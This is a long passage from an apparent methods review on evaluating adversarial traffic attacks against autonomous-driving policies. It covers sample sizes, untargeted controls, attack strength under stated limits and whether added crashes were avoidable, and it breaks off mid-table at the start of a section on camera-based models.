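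Three training seeds are nevertheless common. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trains three policies per configuration and evaluates each nine times in CARLA. The nine evaluations make each policy's score more reliable, but the sample is still only three policies. Tetteh and Fleming note that with three policies per method, a shuffling test cannot give a one-sided p-value below 0.05, even if every policy from one method beats every policy from the other. With paired data, a test that uses only the direction of each policy's change needs at least six policies, all changing in the same direction, to give a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

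### A protocol

1. **State the claim and the smallest drop that matters.** A claim about one policy needs many cases, while a claim about a training method also needs several trained policies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends fixing such bounds in advance. If losses under 5 points are unimportant, both paired intervals for the 1.7-point drop lead to the same decision, since neither reaches 5.

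2. **Freeze the cases and check them.** Tetteh and Fleming asked MetaDrive for scenarios 10,000 to 10,049, expecting new ones. The simulator had a pool of 10,000 and returned scenarios 0 to 49, which belonged to the training pool.

3. **Run the baseline flow against itself.** First repeat some cases with the same seed, which should reproduce them exactly. Then repeat them with different seeds. The average drop should be close to zero, and the discordant pairs show how often an outcome changes without any attack.

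4. **Run a pilot in both flows.** A hundred cases with two seeds each give rough values for D and ρ, from which the tester can work out how many cases the full test needs. New cases are a better use of the budget than more seeds.

5. **Analyse whole cases, and whole policies where there are several.** Average the differences within each case before calculating the interval for one policy. For a training method, calculate one drop per trained policy and base the interval on those drops.

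6. **Allow for the number of comparisons.** Sixteen tests of attacks that do nothing would produce a false alarm more often than not. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), a study of camera-based driving in unfamiliar conditions, runs all its models on the same routes and seeds and applies the Holm correction to its paired tests. With sixteen tests, that correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/16, the next with 0.05/15, and so on, stopping at the first that fails.

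7. **Publish the four counts for each layout, and the outcome of every run if possible.** The entry should give the number of cases, seeds per case and trained policies separately: "200 cases × 10 seeds, 1 policy" tells a reader much more than "2,000 episodes".

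## Does a larger drop mean a stronger attack?

Suppose two attacks are run against the same frozen policy on the same cases, and one lowers its success rate by 30 points while the other lowers it by 5. The first attack did more harm from the same baseline, so it seems natural to call it stronger. By that reasoning, FailMaker, which caused an average drop of 53.8 points across the policies in the 2023 study, is about 22 times as strong as SocialCommAdv, which caused an average drop of 2.4. Zhang and colleagues make a similar comparison when they describe FailMaker's effect as an order of magnitude higher.

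This accurately describes what happened to those four policies, but the drop isn't a property of the attack alone. It also depends on the policy and how often that policy fails anyway, as well as what the attacker can control and how well the attack's designers optimised it. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the attack will hurt the next policy too, or that any policy that survives it is robust, though a developer who hears "strong attack" expects both.

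### The same attacks on three drivers

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (March 2026) presents an attack called ADV-0 and compares it with seven others on 500 scenarios from recorded city traffic. Each test takes two runs, as in the method of Geng and colleagues. In the first run, which serves as the reference, the ego drives through the replayed recording, and the attack uses that drive to plan a path for one other car. In the second, that car follows the planned path whatever the ego does.

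Three of the rival attacks are CAT, SAGE and the simple rule that bends another car's path into the ego's. ADV-0 takes 32 candidate paths from a traffic model and picks the one with the lowest predicted reward for the ego. KING adjusts a path step by step to bring the car closer to the ego, and AdvTrajOpt uses step-by-step adjustments to make the two collide. SEAL uses a network to predict how dangerous a path would be. GOOSE trains an agent by trial and error to shape the curve the car will follow.

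The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the ego collided. One ego only repeats its recorded path, one is a rule-based IDM driver, and one learned to drive in replayed traffic.

| Attack | Replayed ego | Rule-based driver | Learned driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.0 | 16.8 |
| GOOSE | 20.5 | 24.5 | 13.9 |
| KING | 23.3 | 24.5 | 21.3 |
| AdvTrajOpt | 69.6 | 26.9 | 29.0 |
| SEAL | 59.1 | 36.7 | 37.6 |
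| SAGE | 74.5 | 36.5 | 35.4 |
| CAT | 90.1 | 43.1 | 36.8 |
| ADV-0 | 91.1 | 45.8 | 40.7 |
| Simple rule | 100.0 | 74.7 | 69.6 |

CAT's rate of 90.1% was measured against a replayed ego, which cannot brake. It shows that CAT can find a path that crosses a known one at the right moment, but it is weak evidence of how CAT fares against a driver. Against the two egos that can brake, the rate falls to 43.1% and 36.8%. These drivers already collide in 19.0% and 16.8% of the unaltered scenarios, so CAT does not cause all of those collisions. Subtracting these baselines leaves 24.1 and 20.0 percentage points.

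Which attack is stronger also depends on the ego driver. AdvTrajOpt's collision rate is 10.6 points higher than SEAL's against the replayed ego, but 9.8 points lower against the rule-based driver and 8.7 points lower against the learned one. This is probably because AdvTrajOpt fits its path so tightly to the reference run that the ego can escape by braking slightly.

The learned driver collided in 13.9% of episodes under the GOOSE attack, compared with 16.8% without an attack. The difference could be chance, since its margin of error is about ±4.5 points if we treat the two figures as independent samples of 500. The two rates may also count different collisions, because the study defines its collision rate as the share of episodes in which the ego hits the adversary, while the baseline may include collisions with any car. Or the attack may have moved a replayed car that would otherwise have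 run into the ego.

The simple rule causes the largest drop in every column. It needs no training, and it can produce paths that no real driver would take. This freedom explains at least part of its lead over the learned attacks.

### Misinforming vehicles and driving them

The two adversaries in the 2023 study differ in the same way. They are different attacks rather than two strengths of one attack, because changing one setting alone would not turn the milder into the harsher. SocialCommAdv can only falsify the ego's SVO, while FailMaker's training shapes how its vehicles drive. No amount of training could teach SocialCommAdv's vehicles to chase or box in the ego.

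The ratio of 22 therefore compares the harm from misinforming competent drivers with the harm from replacing them. A drop of 2.4 points might be close to the most that misinformation can do to these policies, which would make SocialCommAdv a very good attack of its kind, or it might be far from the most. We can't tell which from the drop alone. Zhang and colleagues deliberately restricted the attacker to avoid overwhelming the ego and to keep the rest of the traffic moving, so a small effect was part of the design.

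### Traffic that is bad for everyone

FailMaker's own vehicles also do badly, so part of the drop in the ego's performance may come from general jams and crashes rather than a targeted attack. Separating the two requires a third traffic flow as an untargeted control, which should be just as disordered but contain no vehicle that gains from the ego's failure.

The drop then splits into two parts:

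drop = (baseline − control) + (control − adversarial),

where each word in brackets stands for the success rate in that flow. The first difference is the cost of disorder and the second is the cost of being the target. At the bottleneck, the SocialComm-trained policy succeeded in 91.2% of baseline episodes and 2.4% of FailMaker episodes. If it completed 60% in the control flow, disorder would account for 31.2 points and targeting for 57.6. If it completed only 10%, disorder would account for 81.2 points and targeting for 7.6, and FailMaker would be mostly a traffic jam.

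A test in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* shows how much harm traffic can do without a target. The ego joins a single motorway lane from a ramp, among eight cars that drive in one of three ways. Some have learned to drive together with the ego, some follow IDM, and some hold a constant speed and react to nothing, as a distracted driver might. Each kind of traffic ran in 500 scenarios:

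| Other cars | Ego's average speed | Collisions per 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained together with the ego | 11.03 m/s | 0 |
| IDM | 5.71 m/s | 0 |
| Constant speed | 1.84 m/s | 15.4 |

The collision counts are averages over five training seeds. The constant-speed cars did not react to the ego, yet its speed was 83% lower among them than in the trained traffic. A second policy, which had trained alone among IDM cars, performed almost the same among the constant-speed cars, with 15.6 collisions and an average speed of 2.10 m/s. Labelling this traffic adversarial would have made the result look like a powerful attack.

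The measured drop also depends on the baseline. The same constant-speed cars slowed the ego by 9.2 m/s relative to the trained traffic, but by only 3.9 m/s relative to the IDM traffic. The drop from the IDM baseline is 68%, close to the 69% of normal speed that policies lost to FailMaker in the 2023 merge. But the losses in success were very different. Among the constant-speed cars, the ego avoided a collision in about 97% of runs and never failed to merge because of dense traffic, while policies in the FailMaker merge lost 87% of their baseline successes. The roads, policies and simulators differ, so the comparison only hints that unresponsive traffic explains a loss of speed more easily than a loss of success.

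Constant-speed cars are too orderly to be a matched control for FailMaker. A closer control would use the same number of vehicles, trained the same way, but with R_ego in their objective replaced by the reward of a background vehicle chosen at random for each episode. This traffic would be as hostile, but toward a vehicle other than the ego. The tester should then check that background vehicles succeed about as often and drive about as fast as they do in FailMaker. Even a good match could overcorrect, because some of FailMaker's disorder probably comes from its cars crowding around the ego. If the control reproduced all of that disorder, the tester would attribute the effect of the crowding to general disorder rather than to the attack.

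A control is easier to build for attacks that move a single car, and the ADV-0 study includes something close to one. When the other car took a candidate path selected using the traffic model's own scores, the learned driver collided in 12.5% of episodes and the rule-based driver in 18.8%. When ADV-0's rule selected from the same model's candidates, the rates were 36.3% and 40.1%, so aiming at the ego added 23.8 and 21.3 percentage points. For the learned driver, this increase is about four points larger than the increase over the unaltered recordings, because giving the other car an ordinary path had lowered collisions. GOOSE's 13.9% is slightly above the learned driver's 12.5% control rate, but GOOSE generates its paths differently and would need its own control.

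### When a small drop comes from a poor attacker

The opposite mistake is to read a small drop as a sign that the policy can handle attacks of that kind. Suppose we fix what an attacker may do: how many cars it controls, which actions they have and what it knows about the ego. Then

largest possible drop within those limits ≥ drop caused by any one attack within them.

Apart from chance errors, a test therefore gives a lower bound on the harm that adversarial traffic can cause. If the search for harmful traffic is poor, that bound can be far below the true value.

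In their 2025 study of adjustable hostility, Guo and colleagues tested three attackers at an intersection against the same kind of learned driver. Each attacker controlled one car and was set to the same middle level of hostility. The learned driver collided in 6% of runs with the first attacker, 42% with the second and 96% with the third. The first attacker, which they adapted from earlier work, slowed down early and averaged 1.4 m/s, while the learned driver accelerated and drove on. A tester who had only that attacker would have concluded that the driver was nearly immune to attack.

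The second and third attackers learned by the same method, but the third also has an attention module, a part of the network that learns which information about nearby vehicles matters most. It is unclear how much the module helps, because another table in the same study lists a collision rate of 44% for what appears to be the third attacker at the same level against the same kind of driver. Both figures are far above 6%.

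Which cars attack can matter as much as how they drive. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu et al., 2026) presents an attack called E2, which steers a few vehicles in simulated traffic towards a collision with the ego. With the number of controlled vehicles held fixed, picking them at random caused failures in 28.6% of runs. Picking vehicles that repeatedly come close to colliding with others raised the rate only to 31.4%. E2 also discards vehicles that could not plausibly reach the ego, such as parked cars, which raised the rate to 53.6%.

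An attacker also needs a good guess of how the ego will respond. In a further test on 20 scenes, the ADV-0 study ran all 32 candidate paths against the learning driver at several stages of its training to find which did the most harm. It then compared two methods of picking the most harmful path from the same candidates. A method that judged them by the ego's behaviour in replayed traffic was right 35% of the time. ADV-0's method, which uses the ego's recent responses, was right 61% of the time.

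The results of that test also show that an attack can look weak because the tester counts something other than what it was optimised for:

| How the attacker picked its path | Crashes | Other failures | Ego's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 31% | 7% | 43.2 |
| By expected collisions | 57% | 8% | 34.6 |
| By lowest expected reward (ADV-0) | 51% | 21% | 29.9 |
| By lowest actual reward | 54% | 23% | 27.6 |

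The attack that looks only for collisions is the strongest when measured by crashes, but it is weaker than ADV-0, which also makes the ego stall or leave its route, when measured by reward or by all failures together. The random pick, another untargeted control, has a crash rate of 31%, more than half that of every targeted attack in the table.

SocialCommAdv's small drops might have been larger if its attackers had been tuned to each tested policy. Its vehicles, like FailMaker's, learned to attack a training partner and never practised on the four policies in the tables. ADV-0 offers some evidence on whether this matters, because it fine-tuned the traffic model against six training partners, each using a different learning algorithm. Fine-tuning raised the learned driver's collision rate from 36.3% to an average of 40.7%, with a range of 39.1 to 42.0%. The lowest figure came from the partner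 that used the same algorithm as the tested driver, so a mismatch between partner and target did not seem to weaken the attack much. Finding out whether the same is true of SocialCommAdv would take a new training run for each policy.

### Harm at a stated limit

It is fairer to compare attacks by how much harm each does under the same limits on the attacker. The limits that are easy to state are the number of attacking vehicles, their maximum acceleration and steering, what they can observe, and how many practice runs they get against the policy. A limit on plausibility is harder to state because measuring how unusual a manoeuvre is requires a model of normal traffic.

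E2 shows how such a limit can work. It starts from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic traffic in many small steps, and adds a push towards failure at each step. In its basic form, the attacker minimises

average of [failure term + λ × ∫ ½ (u/g)² dt],

where the failure term is lower the closer the scene comes to a failure, u is the size of the push, g is the amount of random noise at that step, and λ is the price of pushing. The average of the integral equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between attacked and normal traffic, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A divergence of 3, for example, means that a typical attacked scene is about 20 times as likely under the attack as in normal traffic. A tester could set this number in advance and compare attacks at the same value.

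The published results use two simpler checks: a realism score, which is higher when the simulated vehicles' motion is statistically closer to that of recorded traffic, and the share of runs in which any vehicle leaves the road. On one set of recorded scenes, an older attack called STRIVE caused failures in 51.3% of runs and another, Safe-Sim, in 37.1%. But STRIVE had a lower realism score (0.61, against 0.74 for Safe-Sim), and vehicles left the road in more of its runs (3.3% against 0.3%), so these figures do not show which attack is stronger at equal plausibility. E2 did better than both on all three measures, with failures in 60.3% of runs, a realism score of 0.74 (slightly above Safe-Sim's) and vehicles leaving the road in 0.1% of runs. This is much better evidence that E2 is the stronger attack, at least on those scenes.

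The results also depend on the scenes. On a second collection of recordings, E2 caused failures in 78.6% of runs and Safe-Sim in 57.1%, each about 20 points more than on the first, although nobody had retrained E2.

Guo and colleagues also measured what the limit itself is worth. They switched off either the part of E2 that seeks failures or the part that keeps the traffic feasible:

| What guides the traffic | Failures | Vehicles off the road | Impact speed |
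|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility only | 3.6% | 0.19% | 3.7 m/s |
| Feasibility and attack | 51.4% | 0.10% | 2.1 m/s |
| Attack only | 87.9% | 1.44% | 17.0 m/s |

The feasibility-only row is an untargeted control, and it shows that nearly all of the 51.4% came from the attack. Removing the feasibility limit added another 36 points without making the attacker any more skillful. The extra freedom let it cause much faster crashes, some of which even a perfect driver might not have been able to avoid.

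ADV-0 and CAT both choose among paths from a traffic model. Against the learned driver, ADV-0 produced a collision rate 3.8 points higher than CAT's, but the paths it chose were less likely under the traffic model, because fine-tuning had moved the model towards rare behaviour. The two attacks scored similarly on a separate penalty for implausible motion. Plotting collisions against likelihood for both attacks would show how they rank at equal likelihood, which is still unknown.

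### Curves instead of single drops

A single test shows one point on a curve. Guo and colleagues' 2025 attacker can trace more of it, because one network receives the level of hostility as an input. The road, the car and its three possible actions stay the same while its aim changes, which is what a series of doses requires. At the intersection, they tested a rule-based driver and two learned ones, one of which has a memory of earlier moments. These are the task success rates in percent:

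| Driver | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 98 | 100 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned, no memory | 62 | 46 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned, with memory | 70 | 76 | 66 | 0 | 2 |

Between levels 1 and 3, the driver with memory lost 4 points, the rule-based driver 26 and the driver without memory 34. Between levels 1 and 4, the order changes. The driver without memory lost the least, at 62 points, and the rule-based driver the most, at 98. All three had reached the bottom of the scale by level 4, so the size of each drop reflected only how high the driver had scored at level 1. A tester who used only level 4 to measure the drop would have rated the driver that did worst at each of the first three levels as the most robust.

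One summary of such a curve is the level at which success falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the driver without memory fails at level 2 and the other two fail at level 4. This level is less sensitive to the baseline than the size of the drop is, but it cannot measure degradation in a driver that starts below the threshold.

The levels are not evenly spaced, however. The weight on the adversarial part of the attacker's reward rises from 0.16 at level 1 to 0.45, 0.71, 0.89 and 0.99 at levels 2 to 5. The attacker also starts to earn a reward for collisions at level 3, but the biggest jump in collisions comes at level 4. The rule-based driver's collision rate rises from 0 to 28% at level 3, then to 96% at level 4. A curve like this can rank drivers against one attacker, but its levels have no meaning for a different attacker.

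E2 also has an intensity setting, which multiplies the part of the push that steers traffic toward failure. Guo and colleagues illustrate it with a single random seed at four settings. At low settings, the attack nudges nearby cars, and the ego has a side collision late in the run. At high settings, several vehicles act together, and the ego has a frontal collision earlier. Higher intensity made the failure more severe and also changed its type, which a curve of failure rates alone would not show.

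The kind of failure can also differ between policies when the rate does not. At one fixed setting, E2 caused failures in 51.4% of runs for two different drivers: one that follows a map of lanes by fixed rules, and an IDM driver. The exact tie is partly luck. The percentages fit about 140 runs per driver, which would give each rate a margin of at least 8 points. But the collisions were quite different:

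| Driver | Failures | Front | Side | Rear | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-following | 51.4% | 11.4% | 42.9% | 28.6% | 2.1 m/s |
| IDM | 51.4% | 25.7% | 24.7% | 25.7% | 2.2 m/s |
| BITS (partly learned) | 25.7% | 17.1% | 20.0% | 17.1% | 19.7 m/s |

The three types add up to more than the failure rate, so some runs must count under more than one. The lane-following driver mostly suffered side collisions, which Guo and colleagues attribute to cars cutting in on a planner that sticks to its lane. The IDM driver's collisions were spread almost evenly across the three types. Although the attack lowered both drivers to the same level, a developer would need to fix different things in each.

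BITS failed half as often as the other two, so the attack was weakest against it by failure rate. But when BITS crashed, it was at about nine times the speed of the others.

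## Which added failures did the attack cause, and which could have been avoided?

An attack can cause some crashes and prevent others, and the drop in success rate shows only the net effect. It also combines unavoidable crashes with ones that any competent driver would have avoided. To interpret the added failures, a tester needs to know which of them the attack caused and which of them better driving would have prevented.

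### Equal totals, different crashes

Cars can exchange radio messages about their position, speed and heading. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) simulates an hour of traffic in which some of those messages are false. Of the 1,870 vehicles, 374 are attackers, and another 150 adjust their speed to the messages they receive. One run has no attack, nine runs each use a different group of attacks, and one run combines all nine groups. Routes, random seeds and the choice of attackers are the same in every run.

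Gaber and colleagues call a collision attack-associated if at least one of the cars involved was following a speed command based on a false message at the time. These are six of the eleven runs:

| False messages | Collisions | Change | Attack-associated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | – | 0 |
| Speed | 105 | +39 | 17 |
| False identities and invented vehicles | 76 | +10 | 7 |
| Heading | 75 | +9 | 0 |
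| Acceleration | 62 | −4 | 3 |
| All nine groups | 66 | 0 | 7 |

The combined run had as many collisions as the normal run, yet seven of them were attack-associated. If the attack caused those seven, then at least seven collisions from the normal run did not happen in the attacked one. This can easily happen, because a car that slows down for a false report may reach the next junction a few seconds later and miss the vehicle it would otherwise have hit. Rescued cases cancel spoiled ones in the same way in a test of a single ego vehicle, so a tester learns more from the discordant pairs than from the drop.

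Gaber and colleagues point out that an association does not prove a cause. A car following a false command might have crashed anyway. The "attack-associated" label also misses indirect effects. In one sequence, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and the car that received the message began to move. That car then truthfully reported its own movement, and another car set off in response. If this last car had hit a bystander, the collision would not have counted as attack-associated, because the car was acting on a true message.

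Such knock-on effects may explain part of the speed result, where collisions rose by 39 but only 17 were attack-associated. Most of the smaller changes could be due to chance. If collisions occurred independently at random, the difference between two runs with about 70 collisions each would have a standard deviation of about 12, and only the speed attacks changed the total by more than that. The study doesn't directly measure this variation because it covers one traffic scenario with fixed seeds.

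Near misses, in which two cars came within 1.5 seconds of colliding, are more common. They rose from 794 in the normal run to 859 in the combined run. By the same rough calculation, the standard deviation of that difference is about 41, so the increase of 65 suggests, but does not establish, that the attack made traffic more dangerous.

Gaber and colleagues traced one crash from start to finish, and it is the study's clearest evidence that the attack caused a failure. A stationary car falsely reported a speed of 46 m/s. The car behind it, moving at 0.57 m/s, received a command to speed up to 18 m/s and hit it two seconds later. A tester could confirm the cause by restarting the simulation just before the false message and sending a true one instead. For hostile driving, the tester could restart just before the attacker's manoeuvre, let an ordinary driver take over the attacker's car, and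 see whether the ego still crashes.

### What a reference driver can prove

Even if an attack clearly caused a crash, the ego may have had a way out. A scenario is solvable if at least one possible driving policy could complete it safely. *From Attacks to Curricula* defines this as

max over all policies π of J(π, scenario) ≥ δ,

where J is the total reward that a policy can expect in the scenario, with heavy penalties for crashing or leaving the road, and δ is a minimum safety threshold.

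Testers can't try every policy, so they usually run a reference driver, a strong policy that often has extra information, on the same scenarios. Any scenario it completes without crashing is solvable, but a scenario where it crashes might be solvable too, perhaps by a driver that swerves where the reference braked. The share of scenarios that the reference completes is therefore a lower bound on the share that are solvable.

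*From Attacks to Curricula* (June 2026) introduced AlignADV, which uses a reference driver to make attacks solvable. A traffic model generates 32 paths for one car in a recorded scene, and the reference driver, a rule-based expert, drives the ego vehicle against each one. The expert has access to every other vehicle's exact future path. It brakes if it predicts a collision from the front or side, and accelerates if a car is closing in from behind and the road ahead is clear. A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route.

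The next step is to tune the traffic model on pairs of paths from the same scene. Direct preference optimization, a technique from language model training, makes the path the expert survived more likely relative to the one it didn't survive. If the expert failed against all 32 paths, the preferred path is one where it got further.

Tuning cut the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20 and raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The attacks did not become milder overall, since the mean of the shortest time to collision (the time left before two vehicles hit each other if both keep their speed and direction) barely changed, from 0.582 to 0.577 seconds. But we can infer little from this mean about the paths that tuning removed, because they made up only 4% of the total. Even if the time to collision had been zero on all of them, the mean over the others would have been only 0.61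 seconds.

The expert cannot steer around an attacker, so some of the 606 paths may have been solvable by swerving, and at most 606 were truly unsolvable. Tuning may have removed attacks that would have tested a policy's steering. The percentages are consistent with a total of 15,360 paths, or 32 for each of the study's 480 scenes. If that is the total, the percentages include the 382 scenes set aside for training, and results on unseen scenes alone could be worse.

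The solvable share of the *attacks* may be lower than the 96% found among *candidate* paths, because an attacker picks the candidate most likely to cause a collision, and that candidate is more likely than the others to be unsolvable. The 606 unsolvable paths could all have come from as few as 19 scenes, or every scene could have had at least one. To find out how much of a drop comes from unsolvable attacks, a tester has to run the reference driver against the paths the attacker chose.

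### Four other tests of avoidability

An expert that knows the future sets a standard that no real driver could meet. CARS, the method in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (May 2026), instead attributes a crash to the tested system only if a careful and competent human driver would have avoided it. This standard comes from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. CARS checks it by replaying the adversary's exact path while a model of such a driver controls the ego's speed. The main driver model reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 m/s².

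In recorded city traffic, this model avoided 88.7% of the 408 collisions that CARS generated. Two alternative models avoided 79.7% and 97.1%. All three avoided the same 73.8% of collisions and none avoided 2.2%, so for the remaining 24%, whether a collision counts as avoidable depends on the choice of model. The differences between attacks were much larger. The main model avoided only 7.3% of STRIVE's collisions and 44.8% of Safe-Sim's, so by this standard the ego was not to blame for most of the STRIVE collisions.

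Like AlignADV's expert, these models cannot swerve. At roundabouts the main model avoided only 57.5% of collisions, and steering might have prevented some of the others. The models follow the ego's recorded path at its recorded speed until they start to brake. If the ego approaches a blind junction too fast, the model does too, and it may also be unable to stop in time. The crash then does not count against the ego, although a careful driver would have slowed down earlier.

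A simpler test does without a reference driver. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use language models to write highway scenarios that cause crashes, then examine the last two seconds before each collision. They call the crash avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the ego had at least 5 metres of room to the side or the clear distance ahead exceeded

v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres,

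where v is the ego's speed in metres per second and 6.5 m/s² is an assumed braking limit. This distance is about 57 metres at 60 mph and 37 metres at 48 mph.

Ghazal and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic. It does not check whether the ego could have reached the free space in time or whether another car was about to fill it. A car struck from behind on an open road can also satisfy the rule, even though braking would not have helped.

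The result also depends on the ego's speed. When its target speed was 60 mph, 39.8% of collisions counted as avoidable, compared with 80.3% at 48 mph. About 91% of scenarios ended in a collision at both speeds. Part of the difference may come from the scenarios, because the search ran separately for each speed. For PAFOT, an older search method, the avoidable share was about 31% at both speeds. But under the rule, an ego can make an avoidable crash count as "unavoidable" by speeding.

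Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, search directly for a path that avoids the collision. They keep the other vehicles' motion as recorded and use a grid to compute, step by step, every position, speed and heading the ego could reach. If no safe path exists from half a second before the collision, they start half a second earlier, and so on until they find one. This gives the latest moment when the ego could still have avoided the crash. The ego could have avoided more than 90% of the crashes they generated by acting about two seconds beforehand.

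This search includes steering, so its failure to find a path is much stronger evidence that the collision was unavoidable than one driver's failure. The grid could still miss a very narrow escape. A bigger limitation is that the search holds the other vehicles' motion fixed, when a real attacker might follow the ego vehicle into the next lane, or an ordinary driver might make room.

FREA, an earlier method from Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, applies the idea while the attack is under way. It estimates the ego's largest feasible region, the set of situations from which at least one policy could keep it safe. For a situation s, the method learns

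V(s) = min over policies of (the largest value of h from then on),

where h is −1 while every other vehicle is farther away than a set distance and positive once one comes closer. If V(s) is zero or less, some policy can keep its distance and s is inside the region. The attacker earns its usual reward while the ego is inside. Once the ego leaves the region, or is about to, the attacker's training favours actions that make its situation safer.

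At intersections in one simulated town, the same ego collided in 5.0% of runs with FREA and in 37.5% with an attacker trained without this limit. Some of the additional collisions without the limit may have been avoidable, since the limit also changes how the attacker learns to drive. Chen and colleagues note that the learned region varies with the training settings because their data are limited. The region also depends on keeping a set distance, so an ego outside it may be too close to another car without being certain to crash.

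### When should the ego have acted?

These tests differ in who or what replaces the ego's driver, and in how much time there is to act:

| Test | What replaces the ego's driver | Can it swerve? | When it can first act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignADV | Expert that knows others' future motion | No | Start of the scenario |
| CARS | Model of a careful driver | No | When the model detects a risk |
| Teach-to-Crash | Distance rule | Counts free space only | Two seconds before the crash |
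| Ghodsi and colleagues | Search over possible paths | Yes | As early as needed |
| FREA | Learned estimate of the best policy | Yes | Any moment |

The earlier the ego is allowed to start acting differently, the more crashes count as avoidable. With an early enough start, almost all of them do, because the ego could have taken another road. Calling a crash "avoidable" therefore means little unless the tester specifies the starting point.

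*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, distinguishes careful drivers, who recognise risks in good time, from competent ones, who can handle the car well. A test that starts two seconds before impact mostly measures competence, and it cannot show that the ego should have left a larger gap ten seconds earlier. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that scenario tests focus too much on avoiding collisions to assess good driving as a whole.

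Early caution can prevent a crash. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) compares planners in the same generated collision scenarios. An IDM planner, which often brakes early, crashed less than one that only slightly adjusted the ego's recorded speed, so more of the scenarios would count as solvable with IDM as the reference driver.

But a reference that stops whenever another car approaches would be a poor standard, because it would avoid many crashes while making little progress. The 2023 survey warns that excessive caution undermines mobility. AlignADV guards against this by requiring the reference to finish most of its route. A tester can address the timing problem by starting the same reference at several points, such as ten, five and two seconds before the crash. If it avoids the crash only from the earliest point, the ego probably erred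 by getting into the situation rather than by handling it badly.

### Splitting a 40-point drop

Suppose a policy completes 90 of 100 cases in the baseline flow and 50 in the adversarial flow, while a reference driver completes 70 of the same adversarial cases. It is tempting to split the drop at the reference driver's score:

drop = (90 − 70) + (70 − 50) = 20 + 20 points.

On this reading, the reference could not avoid 20 of the added failures either, and better driving would have avoided the other 20. That is correct if the cases fall out like this:

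| Tested policy | Reference completes the attacked case | Reference fails |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in both flows | 50 | 0 |
| Succeeds only in the baseline flow | 20 | 20 |
| Fails in both flows | 0 | 10 |

The table assumes that the attack rescued no cases, that the reference completes every case the policy completes under attack, and that the reference fails all 10 cases the policy fails in both flows. The three success rates do not guarantee any of this. If the reference instead completes those 10 cases, it avoids only 10 of the 40 added failures. If it fails 30 of the cases that the policy completes under attack, it could avoid all 40. Even without rescues, the reference could show anywhere from 10 to 40 points of the drop to be avoidable. The tester needs the results of individual cases to narrow this range.

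Failures in the other part of the drop may still have been avoidable, because the reference driver may have lacked the right manoeuvre. Running more reference drivers helps, since a case is solvable if any of them completes it. Each added driver can increase the number of failures classed as avoidable but never reduce it.

The reference should also drive the baseline cases. If it completes 95 of them but only 70 under attack, its performance really did drop. If it completes only 72 of the baseline cases, most of its failures under attack may have little to do with the attack, and it is a weak guide to which failures could have been avoided.

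The tester must also decide whether the attackers repeat the motion that defeated the policy or respond to the reference driver. Repeating that motion tests whether the ego vehicle could have escaped that particular attack, but the attackers may miss a reference driver that goes a little faster or slower. If the attackers respond instead, the test shows whether a better driver can cope with this kind of attacker, but the reference driver faces different manoeuvres from the ones that defeated the policy.

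The tester still needs repeated baseline runs to check that the attack, and not chance, caused the 40 added failures.

### Reasons to keep unsolvable scenarios

Unsolvable scenarios are a poor basis for blaming a policy, but they can show how well it limits the damage. Suppose an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead of an ego travelling at 20 m/s, with no room to swerve. Braking at 6 m/s², the ego would need about 33 metres to stop. A policy that brakes at once hits the obstacle at

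√(20² − 2 × 6 × 20) ≈ 12.6 m/s,

with 40% of its original kinetic energy. A policy that never brakes hits it at 20 m/s. Both runs count as one failure, so a success rate cannot distinguish them. Chen and colleagues report collision speed and impulse, a measure of how hard the vehicles hit each other, alongside the collision rate. A test of this kind needs some crashes that braking cannot prevent.

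Removing every scenario that the reference fails would also make it impossible to tell whether a policy does better than the reference. In the worked example, the reference fails in 30 cases. If the tester kept those cases and a new policy completed 10 of them, we would know that those 10 were solvable. A test meant to estimate how often a vehicle will crash on real roads also has to include unavoidable crashes about as often as they occur there.

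The case for removing unsolved scenarios is stronger in training than in testing. When every action leads to the same crash penalty, a policy learns nothing about which action is better, and according to *From Attacks to Curricula*, it may become overly cautious. Training on AlignADV's solvable attacks gave a crash rate of 33.3% in adversarial test scenes, compared with 35.8% for training on CAT's unrestricted attacks. This 2.5-point gain is modest, since the spread between training runs was one to two points. Testers can keep the unsolved scenarios and report them separately, with the reference driver's result and the impact speed for each.

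## How far do camera-based driving models fall in recent tests?

The policies in the 2023 study received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly. A camera-based model has to find those vehicles in images before it can plan around them. Testing it in adversarial traffic therefore requires images of an attack that never happened, and the quality of those images can affect the result.

### 500 recorded segments, each driven twice

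In December 2025, Geng and colleagues published the closest camera-based counterpart to the 2023 study. They tested UniAD and VAD, two models from 2023, on 500 segments of real traffic from Waymo's recordings. Each model drove every segment twice, first in replayed traffic and then with one vehicle aimed at the route the model had just driven.

The platform projects the outlines of vehicles and lane markings into each camera's view, and a generator based on Stable Diffusion turns them into images of street scenes. The generator also receives the previous frame, which keeps the weather and surroundings consistent.

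| Measure | UniAD, replayed | UniAD, attacked | VAD, replayed | VAD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
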